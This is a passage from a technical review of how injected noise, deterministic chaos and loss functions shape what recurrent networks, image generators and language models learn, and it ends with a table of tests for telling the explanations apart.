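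Part of the agreement is unavoidable, because if a network settles both with and without noise, and its average output is right with noise, the shift in its resting point must equal its error without noise. The calculation is useful mainly because it confirms those conditions, which rules out that the networks were failing because they had jumped to a distant state or had run out of time to settle. The comparison covered only the size of the shifts, and only for the function task, so the explanation is less secure for the maze, the cognitive tasks and position tracking.

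One could test the explanation more directly by running the network without noise and replacing each unit's activation function with its average over the noise. If the missing average activity is the only problem, this network should have little bias and no scatter, so it should outperform the original even at the noise level where the original performs best.

### Why only pre-activation noise creates the preference

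Post-activation noise can also shift average activity. Eckstein and Srinivasan give the example of a single ReLU unit that inhibits itself. When its activity is above zero, the ReLU outputs zero and deviations fade slowly. When its activity is below zero, the ReLU's output quickly pushes it back up. Positive deviations therefore last longer, so the average is above zero. If positive deviations fade at rate 1 and negative ones at rate 4, noise of strength σ gives an average of 0.28σ.

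The difference must therefore lie in what training rewards. To study this, the researchers used a network with one unit, which had to hold its activity at a set value r for 50 steps:

h(t+1) = 0.8 h(t) + 0.2 [f(w h(t) + b + s₁ z₁) + s₂ z₂]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of the pre-activation and post-activation noise, and z₁ and z₂ are fresh Gaussian samples. They fixed s₂ at 1, tried 100 values of s₁ from 0 to 2 and 100 values of r from 0 to 1, and set the recurrent weight w to −1, −2, −3 or −4. They trained only the bias b, then set s₁ to zero and checked whether the loss rose.

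A ReLU unit stays closer to its threshold when r is smaller. When post-activation noise dominated, the unit performed best at values of r that kept it far from the threshold, where it had no noise preference. As pre-activation noise grew, the best r decreased to values in or close to the range where a preference appeared. Tanh units behaved similarly near their limits of −1 and 1, except at w = −4, where the preference did not appear at the noise levels tested.

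The reason is a trade-off. Near the threshold, the unit blocks much of the pre-activation noise, but it also blocks part of its own corrective feedback. A rough linear estimate for w = −2 shows the effect:

| Pre-activation noise s₁ | Variance of the activity, far above the threshold | Variance of the activity, at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.048 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

When pre-activation noise is strong, the benefit of blocking it outweighs the loss of feedback. If the only noise is post-activation, blocking has no benefit, so the unit does better away from the threshold.

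This explains the incentive to keep units near their threshold, but larger networks also have to pass signals between units. A ReLU unit at its threshold passes on 34% of the noise variance and, on average, only half of any small change in its input. Doubling its outgoing weight restores the signal, but the noise variance is then 1.36 times what an always-active unit would pass on. Staying near the threshold therefore helps when a unit's output should stay constant or the network can do without its signal. Counting the units within one noise standard deviation of their threshold in networks trained with each kind of noise could show whether this incentive affects larger networks.

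### Overfitting to the noise

Eckstein and Srinivasan describe the noise preference as overfitting, in which the network adapts to the noise in its training environment as well as to the task. They contrast this with the kinds of resonance discussed earlier, in which noise helps a system cross a threshold between states. In their view, resonance occurs only in suboptimal systems, where changing something other than the noise would improve performance. The noise level in their own networks is best only because training has adapted everything else to it.

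The contrast depends on treating the training noise as given. Training the function networks with less noise would also have improved them, so one could call them suboptimal too. The difference in mechanism is clearer, because noise in the function networks changes the average position of the hidden state without switching the network between states.

Dropout, a training method that silences random units, has a similar effect. It lowers the average input to the next layer, so the standard procedure rescales the activity to keep that average the same when dropout is off. Gaussian noise added before a nonlinear function has no such simple correction, because the shift in each unit's average output depends on how close the unit is to its threshold.

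Torre and colleagues' HMM-trained networks are a good test of how far the overfitting explanation applies. As in the function networks, noise must raise the average activity of any ReLU units near their threshold. But removing the noise stops the HMM-trained networks from switching at all, whereas the function networks still compute roughly the right function without it, only less accurately.

Restoring the missing average activity should repair the function networks. In an HMM-trained network, it might restore a preference for one output, or perhaps even some regular movement, but not the unpredictable switching times. A shift in average activity also cannot explain why drawing new random numbers at the same noise level changed the time at which the hidden state left a cluster.

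The training goals also differ. In the function networks, any scatter in the output counted as error, so training rewarded units that damped the noise. An HMM-trained network would fail if it damped all its noise, so its dependence on noise is not overfitting. This dependence doesn't fit Eckstein and Srinivasan's description of resonance either, because no change to the weights could replace the missing randomness unless it made the network chaotic.

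An HMM-trained network can still have both problems, because its output probabilities may also depend on the noise level. A drop in performance at half the noise would not show whether the switches or the probabilities had failed.

### Training noise and working memory

Noise can also help by changing the network that training produces, whether or not the finished network needs noise. *Random noise promotes slow heterogeneous synaptic dynamics important for robust working memory* (Rungratsameetaweemana, Kim and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, January 2025) reports on this effect in networks with 160 excitatory and 40 inhibitory units. The figures here are from the preprint. Each unit had its own time constant τ, which training could set between 20 and 125 milliseconds. A larger τ makes the unit's input current fade more slowly.

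The networks received two stimuli, each either −1 or +1, separated by a delay of 250 milliseconds, and had to indicate whether they matched. During training, the networks received noise through 0, 1, 5 or 10 channels, each carrying its own random signal to the units through trainable weights. The equations also include a weak noise term for every unit, so even the networks with no channels had some noise.

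| Noise channels | Networks that learned the task, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33 |
| 1 | 40 |
| 5 | 46 |
| 10 | 50 |

With noise, more networks succeeded within the limit of 20,000 trials, but those that succeeded needed about the same number of trials at every noise level. In two tasks that required no memory, noise did not improve the success of training and made it slower. The claim in the preprint's abstract that noise speeds up training is therefore only partly right.

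The recurrent weights did not differ significantly between noise levels, but the time constants were significantly longer in the networks trained with more noise, especially for inhibitory units. In the tasks without memory, the inhibitory time constants did not change.

Long time constants alone were not enough. When the researchers set all the time constants to 125 milliseconds in a network trained without noise, its performance fell. Changing only those of the inhibitory units also impaired it, though less. By a rough calculation, with τ = 125 milliseconds and no feedback, 14% of a signal remains after 250 milliseconds and almost nothing after 1,250. To hold a signal for longer, units have to sustain one another's activity through their connections, so training has to set the weights and time constants together.

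The Jacobian during the delay showed the same change. In a network trained with noise, more patterns of deviation faded slowly, close to the boundary of instability. Units with long time constants dominated the slowest patterns, and in the noise-trained networks those units also fired more during the delay. The higher firing rates are more informative than the link between slow units and slow patterns, which arises partly because the Jacobian divides each unit's inputs by its time constant.

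These results seem to contradict the linear theory, in which noise makes a network forget faster. The difference may come from how the equations scale the noise. In Vastola and Rajan's network, the noise per step is fixed, so a longer memory accumulates more of it. In the working-memory networks, each 5-millisecond step multiplies the noise from the channels by 5/τ. Without feedback, a unit with τ = 125 milliseconds has about a seventh of the noise variance of one with τ = 20 milliseconds. A long time constant therefore both preserves the memory and averages out the noise. This does not explain why the inhibitory units changed most, which Rungratsameetaweemana and colleagues also leave unexplained.

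The noise-trained networks remained more accurate when the researchers added noise and lengthened the delay to as much as 1,250 milliseconds. The tests used new random weights to carry the noise to the units, so the networks had not simply adapted to one fixed pattern of noise. All the tests included noise, however, which favours networks trained with it. The results show that these networks tolerate noise better, but not whether they perform better or worse without it.

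*Harnessing Chaos* (Choi, 2025), a university article about the study, quotes Rungratsameetaweemana as saying that the brain works with noise, "integrating the randomness to stabilize your memory". The experiments support the narrower claim that training with noise leads to networks with more stable memories. The slow time constants are part of the trained network and remain when the noise stops.

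These networks could also have a noise preference. Their noise enters before a sigmoid, a function that flattens at both ends, so it can shift average activity as it does in Eckstein and Srinivasan's networks. Such a shift could easily go unnoticed in this task, because the output only has to distinguish +1 from −1. An output of 0.8 instead of 1 would still count as a match, but would be a large error in the sine task. To detect a preference, one would have to freeze the weights, vary the noise, and measure both the output values and the share of correct answers.

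## Whether deterministic chaos can replace the noise

In the explanations so far, the randomness comes from outside the network. Some researchers argue that a network needs variability but not injected noise, because deterministic networks can produce irregular activity themselves. If so, a network that fails when the noise stops may only need a suitably irregular signal, which another deterministic network could supply.

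### How a deterministic process can look random

A network is chaotic if its activity stays bounded but nearby hidden states move apart at an exponential rate. A small deviation d grows on average to d e^(λt) after time t, where λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. It is positive in a chaotic network and negative in one that settles at a stable fixed point. Chaudhuri and Handebagh (2024), in *Harnessing and modulating chaos to sample from neural generative models*, describe the standard example, a network of N units with random connections:

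τ dh/dt = −h + g W tanh(h)

The entries of W are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/N, and the gain g scales all of them. For large N, the eigenvalues of W fill a circle of radius 1, so the state with no activity becomes unstable when g passes 1. Above that value the network is chaotic. In a simulation with 250 units and a gain of 10, changing the starting values by at most 0.0001 soon made the activity unrelated to that of the original run.

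A simple rule shows how chaos could imitate the two-state HMM. The state consists of a label, A or B, and a number x between 0 and 1. If x is below 0.95, the label stays the same and x is divided by 0.95. Otherwise, the label switches and x is replaced with (x − 0.95)/0.05. The rule is deterministic, but if the starting x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the label switches with probability 0.05 at each step, independently of its past. Someone who knows x exactly can predict every switch. For this rule λ is 0.199 per step, so an error of one millionth in x grows to about the width of the whole interval in about 70 steps. Similarly, activity in one part of a network can appear random in another part that receives only a coarse or partial signal from it.

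The entropy rate of these labels, which measures how much new unpredictability each step adds, is also 0.199 (using natural logarithms). In general, a deterministic system cannot generate entropy faster than the sum of its positive Lyapunov exponents, so chaos can replace the noise in this task only if that sum is at least 0.199.

### Learning to switch without noise

In *Learning to imitate stochastic time series in a compositional way by chaos*, Namikawa and Tani (2008) trained noise-free networks on a similar switching task. Two small recurrent networks each learned to trace a closed curve in 25 steps, and a third learned to choose between the two. In the training data, the curve changed after each lap with a fixed probability. The table gives averages over 30 trained systems per probability, and the last column is calculated from the task.

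| Target chance of switching per lap | Chance in trained networks | Largest Lyapunov exponent | Entropy rate of the target per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.451 | 0.0011 | 0.028 |
| 0.25 | 0.276 | 0.0021 | 0.022 |
| 0.125 | 0.151 | 0.0028 | 0.015 |

More than 90% of the systems were chaotic, and they switched about as often as they should. But if the exponents are per step, they look too small to supply the target's entropy. In the first row, that would take at least 26 directions growing as fast as the fastest one, and each system had only 35 recurrent units. So the switches were probably more predictable than those in the training data.

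The chaos was also fragile. On a harder task with nine curves, the largest Lyapunov exponent kept changing sign while the training error fell steadily. One system trained on two curves was periodic after 10,000 training steps and chaotic ten steps later. Adding Gaussian noise with a variance of only 0.0001 to the periodic version's input made its activity similar to the chaotic version's. Systems trained on too little data stayed periodic despite weak noise, which suggests they had memorized their training sequences.

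In *Designing spontaneous behavioral switching via chaotic itinerancy*, Inoue, Nakajima and Kuniyoshi (2020) deliberately build switching into a chaotic network. They train the network to follow a repeatable path for each of several symbols, then add a feedback loop that picks the next symbol from the current activity. Small differences in activity, amplified by the chaos, determine the choice.

### Networks that serve as one another's noise

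Dold, Bytschok and colleagues (*Stochasticity from function*, 2019) removed the noise from networks of spiking neurons that sample from Boltzmann distributions. A neuron in such a network counts as 1 during the short period after a spike when it cannot fire again, and as 0 otherwise. Normally, a rapid stream of random spikes from outside the network makes its firing probabilistic. In the new design, each neuron instead receives spikes from other networks that are sampling from their own distributions.

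The main simulation had 100 networks of six neurons, sparsely connected to one another, each with a different random target. Some neurons fired spontaneously at the start, and inhibitory connections soon broke up the regular activity. Learning then changed each weight in proportion to

(target probability that both neurons are 1) − (actual probability that both are 1)

with a similar rule for the biases. The researchers also tested the idea on analog hardware and with four larger networks that recognized and generated images of handwritten characters.

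| Test | Measure | Without injected noise | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 simulated networks | Median divergence from the target | 0.00106 | 0.00105, with random spikes |
| 15 networks on analog hardware | Median divergence from the target | 0.040 | 0.025, with random spikes |
| Image recognition | Median accuracy | 91.5% | 94.0%, with ordinary Boltzmann machines |

The first row is the clearest evidence that injected noise is unnecessary, because analog hardware has physical variability of its own.

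Learning matters because spikes from a working network are less random than the spikes they replace. An active neuron tends to fire in evenly spaced bursts, so the total background input fluctuates less than it would with random spikes at the same rate. The receiving neuron then responds more steeply to its other inputs, as if their weights were larger. If the fluctuations have 90% of the usual standard deviation, multiplying the network's own weights and biases by 0.9 corrects this.

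The other problem is that background input can be correlated between neurons. Two neurons with positively correlated input tend to fire together even if they are not connected, much as if they had a positive weight between them. The learning rule lowers the actual weight until they fire together as often as the target requires. Random wiring also helps, because a shared input that excites one neuron and inhibits another makes them less likely to fire together. Pairwise weights cannot cancel every dependence among three or more neurons, but the low divergence suggests that little of this dependence remained within each network.

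The divergence compares each network with its own target, so it does not show whether samples from different networks are independent. Because the networks drive one another, their samples may be dependent, and a circuit that combined them could still give wrong results.

### A shared deterministic source

A separate network can also serve purely as a source of noise. Jordan, Petrovici and colleagues (2019), in *Deterministic networks for probabilistic computing*, compared three ways to supply noise to a sampling network of 100 on-off units: private Gaussian noise for each unit, a limited pool of independent random sources, and a recurrent network of deterministic units. In the main comparison, each unit drew 200 inputs from a pool of 222, so two units shared about 180 sources. The pool of independent sources gave a large sampling error even in long runs, while the deterministic network gave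 an error close to that of private noise.

A network whose units are correlated works better as a noise source than independent sources do, because its correlations reduce the covariance between the noise inputs to different units. For any two units, this covariance has two parts, one from the sources they share and one from correlations between different sources. The first part is positive if each source only excites or only inhibits. In a network dominated by inhibition, a rise in total activity triggers more inhibition, which makes the second part negative, so that it nearly cancels the first.

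In a simplified case with equal weights, if inhibition held the total activity of the 222 sources constant, the correlation between any two would be −1/221, or about −0.0045. Correlations this weak would cancel the covariance completely, but they would also reduce the variance of each unit's noise input by 90%, so the connections from the source would have to be stronger.

Jordan and colleagues found that a few hundred units could supply noise to networks of thousands of units. The method failed when the noise network was so densely connected that it settled at a fixed point. The simulations with on-off units were not fully deterministic, because random numbers still decided when units updated. The researchers obtained similar results with spiking neurons, which do not need random update times.

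Chaudhuri and Handebagh used a chaotic network instead of the usual Gaussian random numbers as the input to an image generator. They trained the generator on photographs of faces with the chaotic network's gain at 4. The generator still produced good images when they changed the gain to 2 or 8 without retraining, and successive images changed faster at the higher gain. Gain could therefore control the speed of sampling, though the evidence is a visual comparison of images.

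### Chaos that appears during training

In Terada and Toyoizumi (2024), *Chaotic neural dynamics facilitate probabilistic computations through sampling*, the same network generates the variability and uses it. The network must use two unreliable sets of sensory neurons to infer which of five directions an object lies in. The inputs stay fixed for 200 steps, and at each step the most strongly driven output unit gives one sample. Training compares the histogram of samples with the correct posterior.

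The learning method adds random perturbations to the units and adjusts the weights according to whether the error falls. After training, the perturbations stop and the network is deterministic. During training, the network's largest Lyapunov exponent rose from negative to positive as the error fell, so the network became chaotic while learning to sample. It also sampled correctly from the prior when it received no input, although it had always received input during training.

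When the researchers slightly changed the starting state of a trained network, the later activity and the order of the samples changed drastically, but the histogram hardly changed. They suggest using this sensitivity to distinguish chaos from noise, because a system driven by noise can have similar activity without being so sensitive. In a simulation, both runs of the noisy system would need the same random numbers, or the noise alone would make them differ.

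In a second task, the network had to move between three outputs with probabilities that depended on the input. It approximately matched these probabilities, so chaos can drive transitions as well as produce a histogram. Terada and Toyoizumi note that harder tasks would need more entropy, which usually involves stronger chaos, and that this may make performance worse.

In *Generative modeling through internal high-dimensional chaotic activity*, Fournier and Urbani (2024) trained networks to generate images without injected noise. Fixed random connections made the networks chaotic, while trained symmetric connections pulled the activity towards realistic images. The images were best at time 100, the time used in training. By time 1,000 the activity had reached fixed points, so a single long run would not keep producing new images. These networks need no injected noise while they run, but each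 image began from a new random state, which supplied at least part of the variety.

### What a chaotic source costs

A separate chaotic source needs its own units, and one with nearly independent outputs for all 100 noise inputs of an HMM-trained network might be larger than the 150-unit network it serves. The extra units are easier to justify when one source serves many networks. Dold and colleagues avoid them by giving every neuron a sampling task, but this makes the networks depend on one another.

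When chaos arises inside the network that does the computing, its fluctuations depend on the input and on the network's current state. *Discrete signaling mediates chaotic regularization in recurrent neural networks* (2026) points out that small differences in input would be expected to cause abrupt shifts in activity. Its theory shows that disordered chaotic networks can still perform demanding computations with such a rough code, so this sensitivity complicates the use of chaos but does not rule it out. The network also has a weaker guarantee of sampling correctly from every starting state. *Stochastic Computations in Cortical Microcircuit Models* notes that deterministic networks violate the assumptions of its convergence theorems for noisy spiking networks.

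Training can also destroy the chaos. *Complexity without chaos* (2012) trained a random network of 800 units to repeat a two-second path that it had produced itself. The trained network followed this path almost perfectly under injected noise, but the same noise still disrupted its response to an untrained input. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) concludes that chaos can be useful but must be controlled during training. Terada and Toyoizumi found that their perturbation method produced chaos more reliably than gradient-based methods.

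Internal chaos depends on the network's own state, so training can remove it if it increases the loss. Training can also make a network less sensitive to injected noise, but it cannot stop the noise. Changing the wiring may be one way to control the chaos. *Task-specific programming of chaos in neural circuits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that rewiring a model circuit can switch its chaos on and off.

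### Swapping the noise for another signal

The injected noise in a simulation is itself deterministic. A pseudo-random number generator computes each number from its internal state, so the same starting value always gives the same sequence. In an earlier version of their paper, Jordan, Petrovici and colleagues (2017) remark that giving every neuron private noise amounts to giving each its own generator. A simulated noisy network and its generators therefore form one larger deterministic system, and no experiment on it can show a need for true randomness. The numbers only need to have suitable statistics and be independent of the network's state.

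Whether a given network needs noise in particular can be tested by freezing its weights and replacing the noise in three ways:

1. Play back noise recorded during other runs, using a different stretch each time. Playing a run's own noise back from the same starting state would only reproduce that run.
2. Use a signal from a separate chaotic network, matched to the original noise in its distribution, variance, correlations over time and correlations between channels.
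3. Use the same chaotic source, but let the tested network's activity influence it.

If the network works as well with both recorded noise and the chaotic signal, it needs fluctuations with certain statistics, and noise is just one way to provide them. If it works with recorded noise but not with the chaotic signal, the two probably differ in a property that matters and was not matched. If only the third signal, which the network influences, fails, the network may need fluctuations that are independent of its own state, though its influence may also have changed the signal's statistics.

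The chaotic signal must match the noise's correlation over time as well as its variance. Take the earlier example of a population that keeps 95% of its accumulated noise at each step. If successive values of the signal have a correlation of 0.9, which fades by the same factor at each further step, the accumulated variance is about 13 times as large as with fresh noise of the same variance. A network that accumulates noise might then switch far too often solely because of these correlations. Taking every 44th value of the signal would reduce the correlation to about 0.01, but the source would have to run for 44 times as many steps.

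Retraining the network with the new signal tests only whether it can learn the task with that source. Dold and colleagues show that this is possible for sampling, because their networks adapted to the correlations. A network with frozen weights cannot adapt, and Jordan and colleagues warn that networks trained with one kind of noise will not perform well with noise that has different correlations.

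The networks of Torre and colleagues would suit this test well because they settle at a fixed point without input, so they have no lasting chaos of their own that could confound the result. If a matched chaotic signal produced the same distribution of dwell times as freshly drawn Gaussian noise, the switching would need irregular input, but that input would not have to be random.

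## When training makes a network use noise and when it learns to ignore it

A matched chaotic signal could show what kind of irregularity a network needs, but not why training made the network need it. The loss accounts for much of the difference between Torre and colleagues' HMM-trained networks, where noise supplies variety that the task requires, and Eckstein and Srinivasan's function networks, where noise only adds error.

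### What squared error charges for noise

Suppose that, for a given input, a network's output y varies with the injected noise and the target t may vary too. Then

average of (y − t)² = (mean of y − mean of t)² + Var(y) + Var(t) − 2 Cov(y, t)

where Var is the variance and Cov the covariance. If the target is fixed, the last two terms are zero, leaving the squared bias and the variance of the output. Any variation that noise adds to the output is pure cost, so the network does best to suppress it.

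The same is true of a random target if the noise is independent of it, because the covariance is still zero and the network cannot affect Var(t). For example, if the target is +1 or −1 with equal probability, a constant output of 0 has an average squared error of 1. A random output of +1 or −1 is right half of the time and off by 2 otherwise, so its average squared error is 2. The constant output has the lower error even though the target is never 0 and only the random output has the right distribution.

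Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, avoids the meaningless average because the network outputs a probability for each value. In the example, the best output is 0.5 for each, which gives a loss of 0.69. If noise switched that probability between 0.1 and 0.9, the average loss would rise to 1.20. The random choice between +1 and −1 comes afterwards, outside the network, so this loss does not reward noise inside it either.

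### Losses that reward variety

The Sinkhorn divergence compares whole batches of sequences, so it penalizes a lack of variety. Torre and colleagues start every sequence from the same hidden state, which rules out random starting states as a source of that variety. Only the injected noise can then make long runs end at different times in different sequences, so the network has to let the noise affect its output.

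The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a loss for training forecasting models, explicitly rewards variety in a model's outputs. The model runs several times on the same input with different noise. The loss is the average absolute error minus half the average absolute difference between two runs. Ephrati and Woodfield (2025), in *Trajectory learning for ensemble forecasts via the continuous ranked probability score*, point out that a wider spread between runs would by itself lower this loss, but it usually also increases the error. The table applies three losses to a target of +1 or −1.

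| Chance of +1 | Output | Squared error | Absolute error | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Always 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | Random, +1 half of the time | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 80% | Always 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 80% | Always +1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 80% | Random, +1 80% of the time | 1.28 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The mean minimises squared error, and the more common value minimises absolute error. The random output is best only under the CRPS, and only while the target is uncertain. If the target were always +1, a constant output of +1 would be best under all three losses.

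The reward also depends on how one estimates the spread. The standard formula averages over all pairs of runs, including each run paired with itself, which halves the spread term when there are only two runs. For the 80% target, the best solution with two runs is to ignore the noise and always output +1. With 20 runs, the best share of +1 is about 82%, close to the correct 80%. The "fair" version of the score removes this bias by averaging only over pairs of different runs.

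Networks can keep some spread even when the target is fixed. In *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems*, Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues (2026) trained noise-injected networks with a CRPS loss to predict four simulated physical systems. The simulations are deterministic, so an ideal network would have no spread. But training data and network capacity are limited, so a network may be unable to distinguish two states that lead to different futures. The target is then in effect random for that network, and the loss rewards a spread that covers both futures. The networks' prediction intervals were typically more reliable than those of generative models trained on a compressed version of the data.

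### Image generators that ignored their noise

A network may not learn to use noise even when there is a reason to use it, as an early failure shows. In *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016) trained generators to turn one kind of image into another, such as a map into an aerial photograph. They note that squared error tends to produce blurry images because the average of all plausible images minimises it, just as 0 does in the example above.

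Their loss had two parts. One came from a discriminator, a second network that learned to tell generated images from real ones. The other was the absolute difference between the generated image and the real one, weighted by 100. The researchers also gave the generator Gaussian noise so that it could produce several different photographs from one map. In their first experiments, the generator "simply learned to ignore the noise". They replaced the Gaussian noise with dropout, which they left on after training, but the outputs still varied only slightly.

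*Toward Multimodal Image-to-Image Translation* explains that this loss does little to make the generator use the noise. The 2017 paper adds that other researchers had seen similar networks ignore their noise. The table above helps to explain this, since making the output random at best leaves the absolute error unchanged and often raises it. Each training input also came with only one real image, so a generator could in principle fit every training pair without noise.

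A generator without noise cannot reproduce the full range of photographs that fit a map, so the discriminator should have encouraged the generator to use noise. But this discriminator judged small patches of one image at a time, and one plausible photograph per map may be enough to pass. A lack of variety is much easier to detect when the loss compares thousands of outputs together, as in the HMM-trained networks. Generators can even ignore their main input. When Isola and colleagues removed the absolute-difference term and hid the input from the discriminator, the generator produced nearly the same image whatever the input.

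### Noise that carries information about the target

Even squared error can reward noise if training pairs the noise with the target, because the covariance in the formula is then no longer zero. Flow matching, one of the generative methods that Greenbury and colleagues tested, works this way. During training, one mixes a data value x with a Gaussian number e:

mixture = (1 − s) e + s x

where s runs from 0 to 1. From the mixture and s, the network predicts x − e, the direction from the noise to the data, and the loss is the squared error of this prediction. To generate a value, one starts from a fresh Gaussian number and follows the predicted direction until s reaches 1.

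If x is +1 or −1 with equal probability, a perfectly trained network maps every positive starting number to +1 and every negative one to −1. The noise determines which value the network produces, even though the network was trained only with squared error. The diffusion method that Radmard and colleagues used to train memory networks also makes the noise part of the training target.

Language models can learn from paired noise too. Normally, such a model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a random number u between 0 and 1 selects one. In *Parallel Token Prediction for Language Models*, Draxler, Will and colleagues (2025) instead feed u into the network. For each token in the training text, they use an existing model's probabilities to find the range of u that would have selected it. They draw u from that range and train the network to predict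 the token. In the example with +1 and −1, u could be below 0.5 for −1 and above 0.5 for +1. A network that uses u can then reduce its squared error from 1 to 0.

This lets the network predict several tokens at once, because the first random number already fixes the first token. In one coding example, a network that predicted two tokens independently produced incompatible pairs, such as "import find", about 60% of the time. The network that received the random numbers did so less than 1% of the time. When both kinds of network drafted code for a larger model to check, the larger model accepted 7.0 tokens per step from the network that received the random numbers and 6.2 from the one that didn't.

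That method relied on an existing language model. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (Draxler, Geyer and colleagues, 2026) instead trained models with up to 3 billion parameters directly on text. The same weights both compute the token probabilities needed to choose the random inputs and reconstruct the tokens from those inputs in blocks of 16. The random inputs are 512 fixed vectors, and in each context the share assigned to a token approximately matches its probability.

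The models generate text from randomly drawn vectors by taking the most likely token at each position, so all the variety comes from the input noise. After further training, the models with 1.3 and 3 billion parameters matched or exceeded comparable ordinary models and answered 2.3 to 5.7 times faster. This is strong evidence that large networks will use noise when the loss makes it informative.

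### Random prefixes in language models

It is less clear why a network should use noise that has no planned connection to the target. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) put a string of random characters, called a seed, in front of each training example. After training, they gave the network new seeds and checked whether it produced new examples.

They used four tasks:

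- name two children and then their shared parent in a graph learned during training;
- name three connected points in such a graph;
- list, in scrambled order, connections that form a circle;
- list, in scrambled order, connections that form a line.

The score was the share of outputs that were valid, absent from the training data and different from one another. The networks were the 2-billion-parameter language model Gemma and an 86-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

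The clearest test used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. Without a seed, every run gives the same output, so 1,000 runs can score at most 0.001. With seeds, greedy decoding produced varied and valid new outputs, and the variety can only have come from the seeds. Longer seeds improved the score.

Seeds also worked at least as well as random choice at the output. In the larger model, ordinary sampling without seeds scored close to zero because the outputs were so repetitive. In the smaller model, the advantage of seeds in the first two tasks depended on limiting each choice to the 50 most likely tokens, which restricts the randomness at the output. Seeds did not help diffusion models on the same tasks.

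Random choice at the output could in principle solve these tasks. Unlike the HMM-trained networks, a language model receives its chosen tokens as input, so an early random choice can influence later ones. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that a seed lets the network settle on one plan at the start instead of keeping several possibilities open, but they call this speculative. They also say they don't understand why arbitrary seeds produce useful variety.

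The covariance may explain the benefit. Across all possible examples, the seed is unrelated to the text that follows. But if each example in a finite training set keeps its seed throughout training, the seed identifies the example, and a network can use it to lower its training loss. The network may then respond to a new seed with a new combination of what it has learned. One could test this by drawing a fresh seed each time an example is repeated, which should remove most of the benefit if the fixed pairs are responsible.

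Later work gives reason for caution about the comparison with output sampling, because it shows that plain temperature sampling is a weak baseline. *Multiple Token Divergence* (2025) used the same four tasks and changed only how the model chooses its output, moving the choice towards or away from the predictions of a simpler part of the model. Combined with a suitable sampling temperature, which sets how random the choice is, this method scored significantly higher on all four tasks than adjusting the temperature alone. The idea of a random plan may extend to images. In *Visual General Intelligence* (2026), Aditi Raghunathan, who also worked on the seed experiments, proposes choosing a random plan for each image, such as its layout, before generating the details.

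Random text can also change the output of a model that wasn't trained to use it. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested language models that grade answers by adding 64 random characters to the prompt, with an instruction to ignore them. Under greedy decoding, the outputs varied about as much as they would at a sampling temperature of 0.5. A change of verdict is a fault here because the characters are irrelevant to the answer being graded. Variation shows that noise affects the output, but it counts as use only if it improves performance on the task. The score in the seed experiments is better evidence of use because it counts only valid, new and distinct outputs.

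### Units that are silent without noise

A network can depend on noise completely even if its target is fixed. Ikemoto (2026), in *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks*, studies networks without feedback whose hidden units work only with noise. Each unit draws two random numbers and outputs 1 if its input lies between them, and 0 otherwise. If F is the probability that a random number falls below the input, the unit outputs 1 with probability

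2F(1 − F)

This probability peaks at 0.5 and falls on both sides. Without noise, the two numbers are equal, so no input can lie between them and the unit always outputs 0.

The network runs 64 times on each input, and the loss is the squared error of the average output. If the runs are independent, averaging divides the contribution of scatter between runs to the loss by 64. With two hidden layers of 64 units and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, a network trained to compute a sine reached an average squared error of 0.00057. Even if scatter caused all of this error, the standard deviation of a single run's output would be about 0.19.

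Without noise, the hidden layers are silent and the output is constant. The best constant has an average squared error of 0.5 over a full period of the sine, almost 900 times the error with noise. This dependence comes from the design of the units, not from training. A unit without noise also receives no learning signal, so training cannot produce a network that works without noise.

Training also worked well at noise levels from 0.2 to 1.0. Ikemoto trained a separate network at each level, so this result does not show how sensitive a trained network is to a change in noise.

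The noise has a second use during training. The usual method, backpropagation, sends errors backwards through the connection weights. Ikemoto instead estimates these weights from how random fluctuations in one layer affect the next. Networks trained with these estimates reached an error of 0.00056 on the sine task, practically the same as with backpropagation.

Despite this dependence, the trained network does not need randomness to compute a sine. One can replace each unit's random output with its average, 2F(1 − F), which is a smooth function of the input. A network that fails completely without noise may therefore need only the average response that noise gives its units.

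### How far the loss predicts the use of noise

The loss function is a fairly good guide to whether noise should affect the network's output. Squared error and cross-entropy favour suppressing noise that is independent of the target. A loss that compares distributions favours keeping such noise when the input doesn't fully determine the target. If the noise carries information about the target, any of these losses can favour using it.

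Training does not always reach the solution with the lowest loss, as with the image generators. The HMM-trained networks also had no noise-driven switching at first, although the loss function did not change during training. Energy use can matter too, since noise remained in Aitchison and colleagues' sampling networks only because removing it took energy.

The loss is much less useful for predicting whether a trained network needs its noise. Eckstein and Srinivasan's function networks had a fixed target but still developed a noise preference, because training could not remove the noise. A network can therefore suppress random variation in its output and still depend on the noise level.

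To test the role of the loss directly, one could retrain Torre and colleagues' networks with the same noise and starting state, but with squared error against individual HMM sequences. For the two-state HMM, the best values for the three outputs would then be constant at 0.495, 0.01 and 0.495. If the original loss makes these networks use noise, the retrained networks should not show noise-driven switches between outputs.

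## Tests that tell the explanations apart

To find out what the noise does in a trained network, one has to test the network with its weights frozen, because the loss is not enough to determine this. The experimenter changes the noise, the starting state or the activity of chosen units, then measures the average output, its variability and the dwell times separately, because an overall performance score can fall for several reasons.

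| Test | If noise triggers switches | If noise supplies samples | If the network has adapted to a noise level | If the network generates its own chaos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the noise | Switching stops | Activity settles at one value | The task still works, with shifted outputs | Irregular activity continues |
| Sweep the noise level | Dwell times usually change | The spread of the outputs changes | Bias is smallest near the training level | Weak noise barely changes the statistics |
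| Replay the same noise from different starting states | Runs usually come together and switch at the same steps | Runs usually come together | Runs come together | Runs stay apart |
| Limit the noise to a few directions | Switching survives if the triggering directions keep their noise | Samples vary in fewer directions | Part of the shift in the outputs appears | Little changes |
| Silence units, with matched controls | A few units stop the switching | The distribution changes shape | Outputs shift | The chaos may stop |
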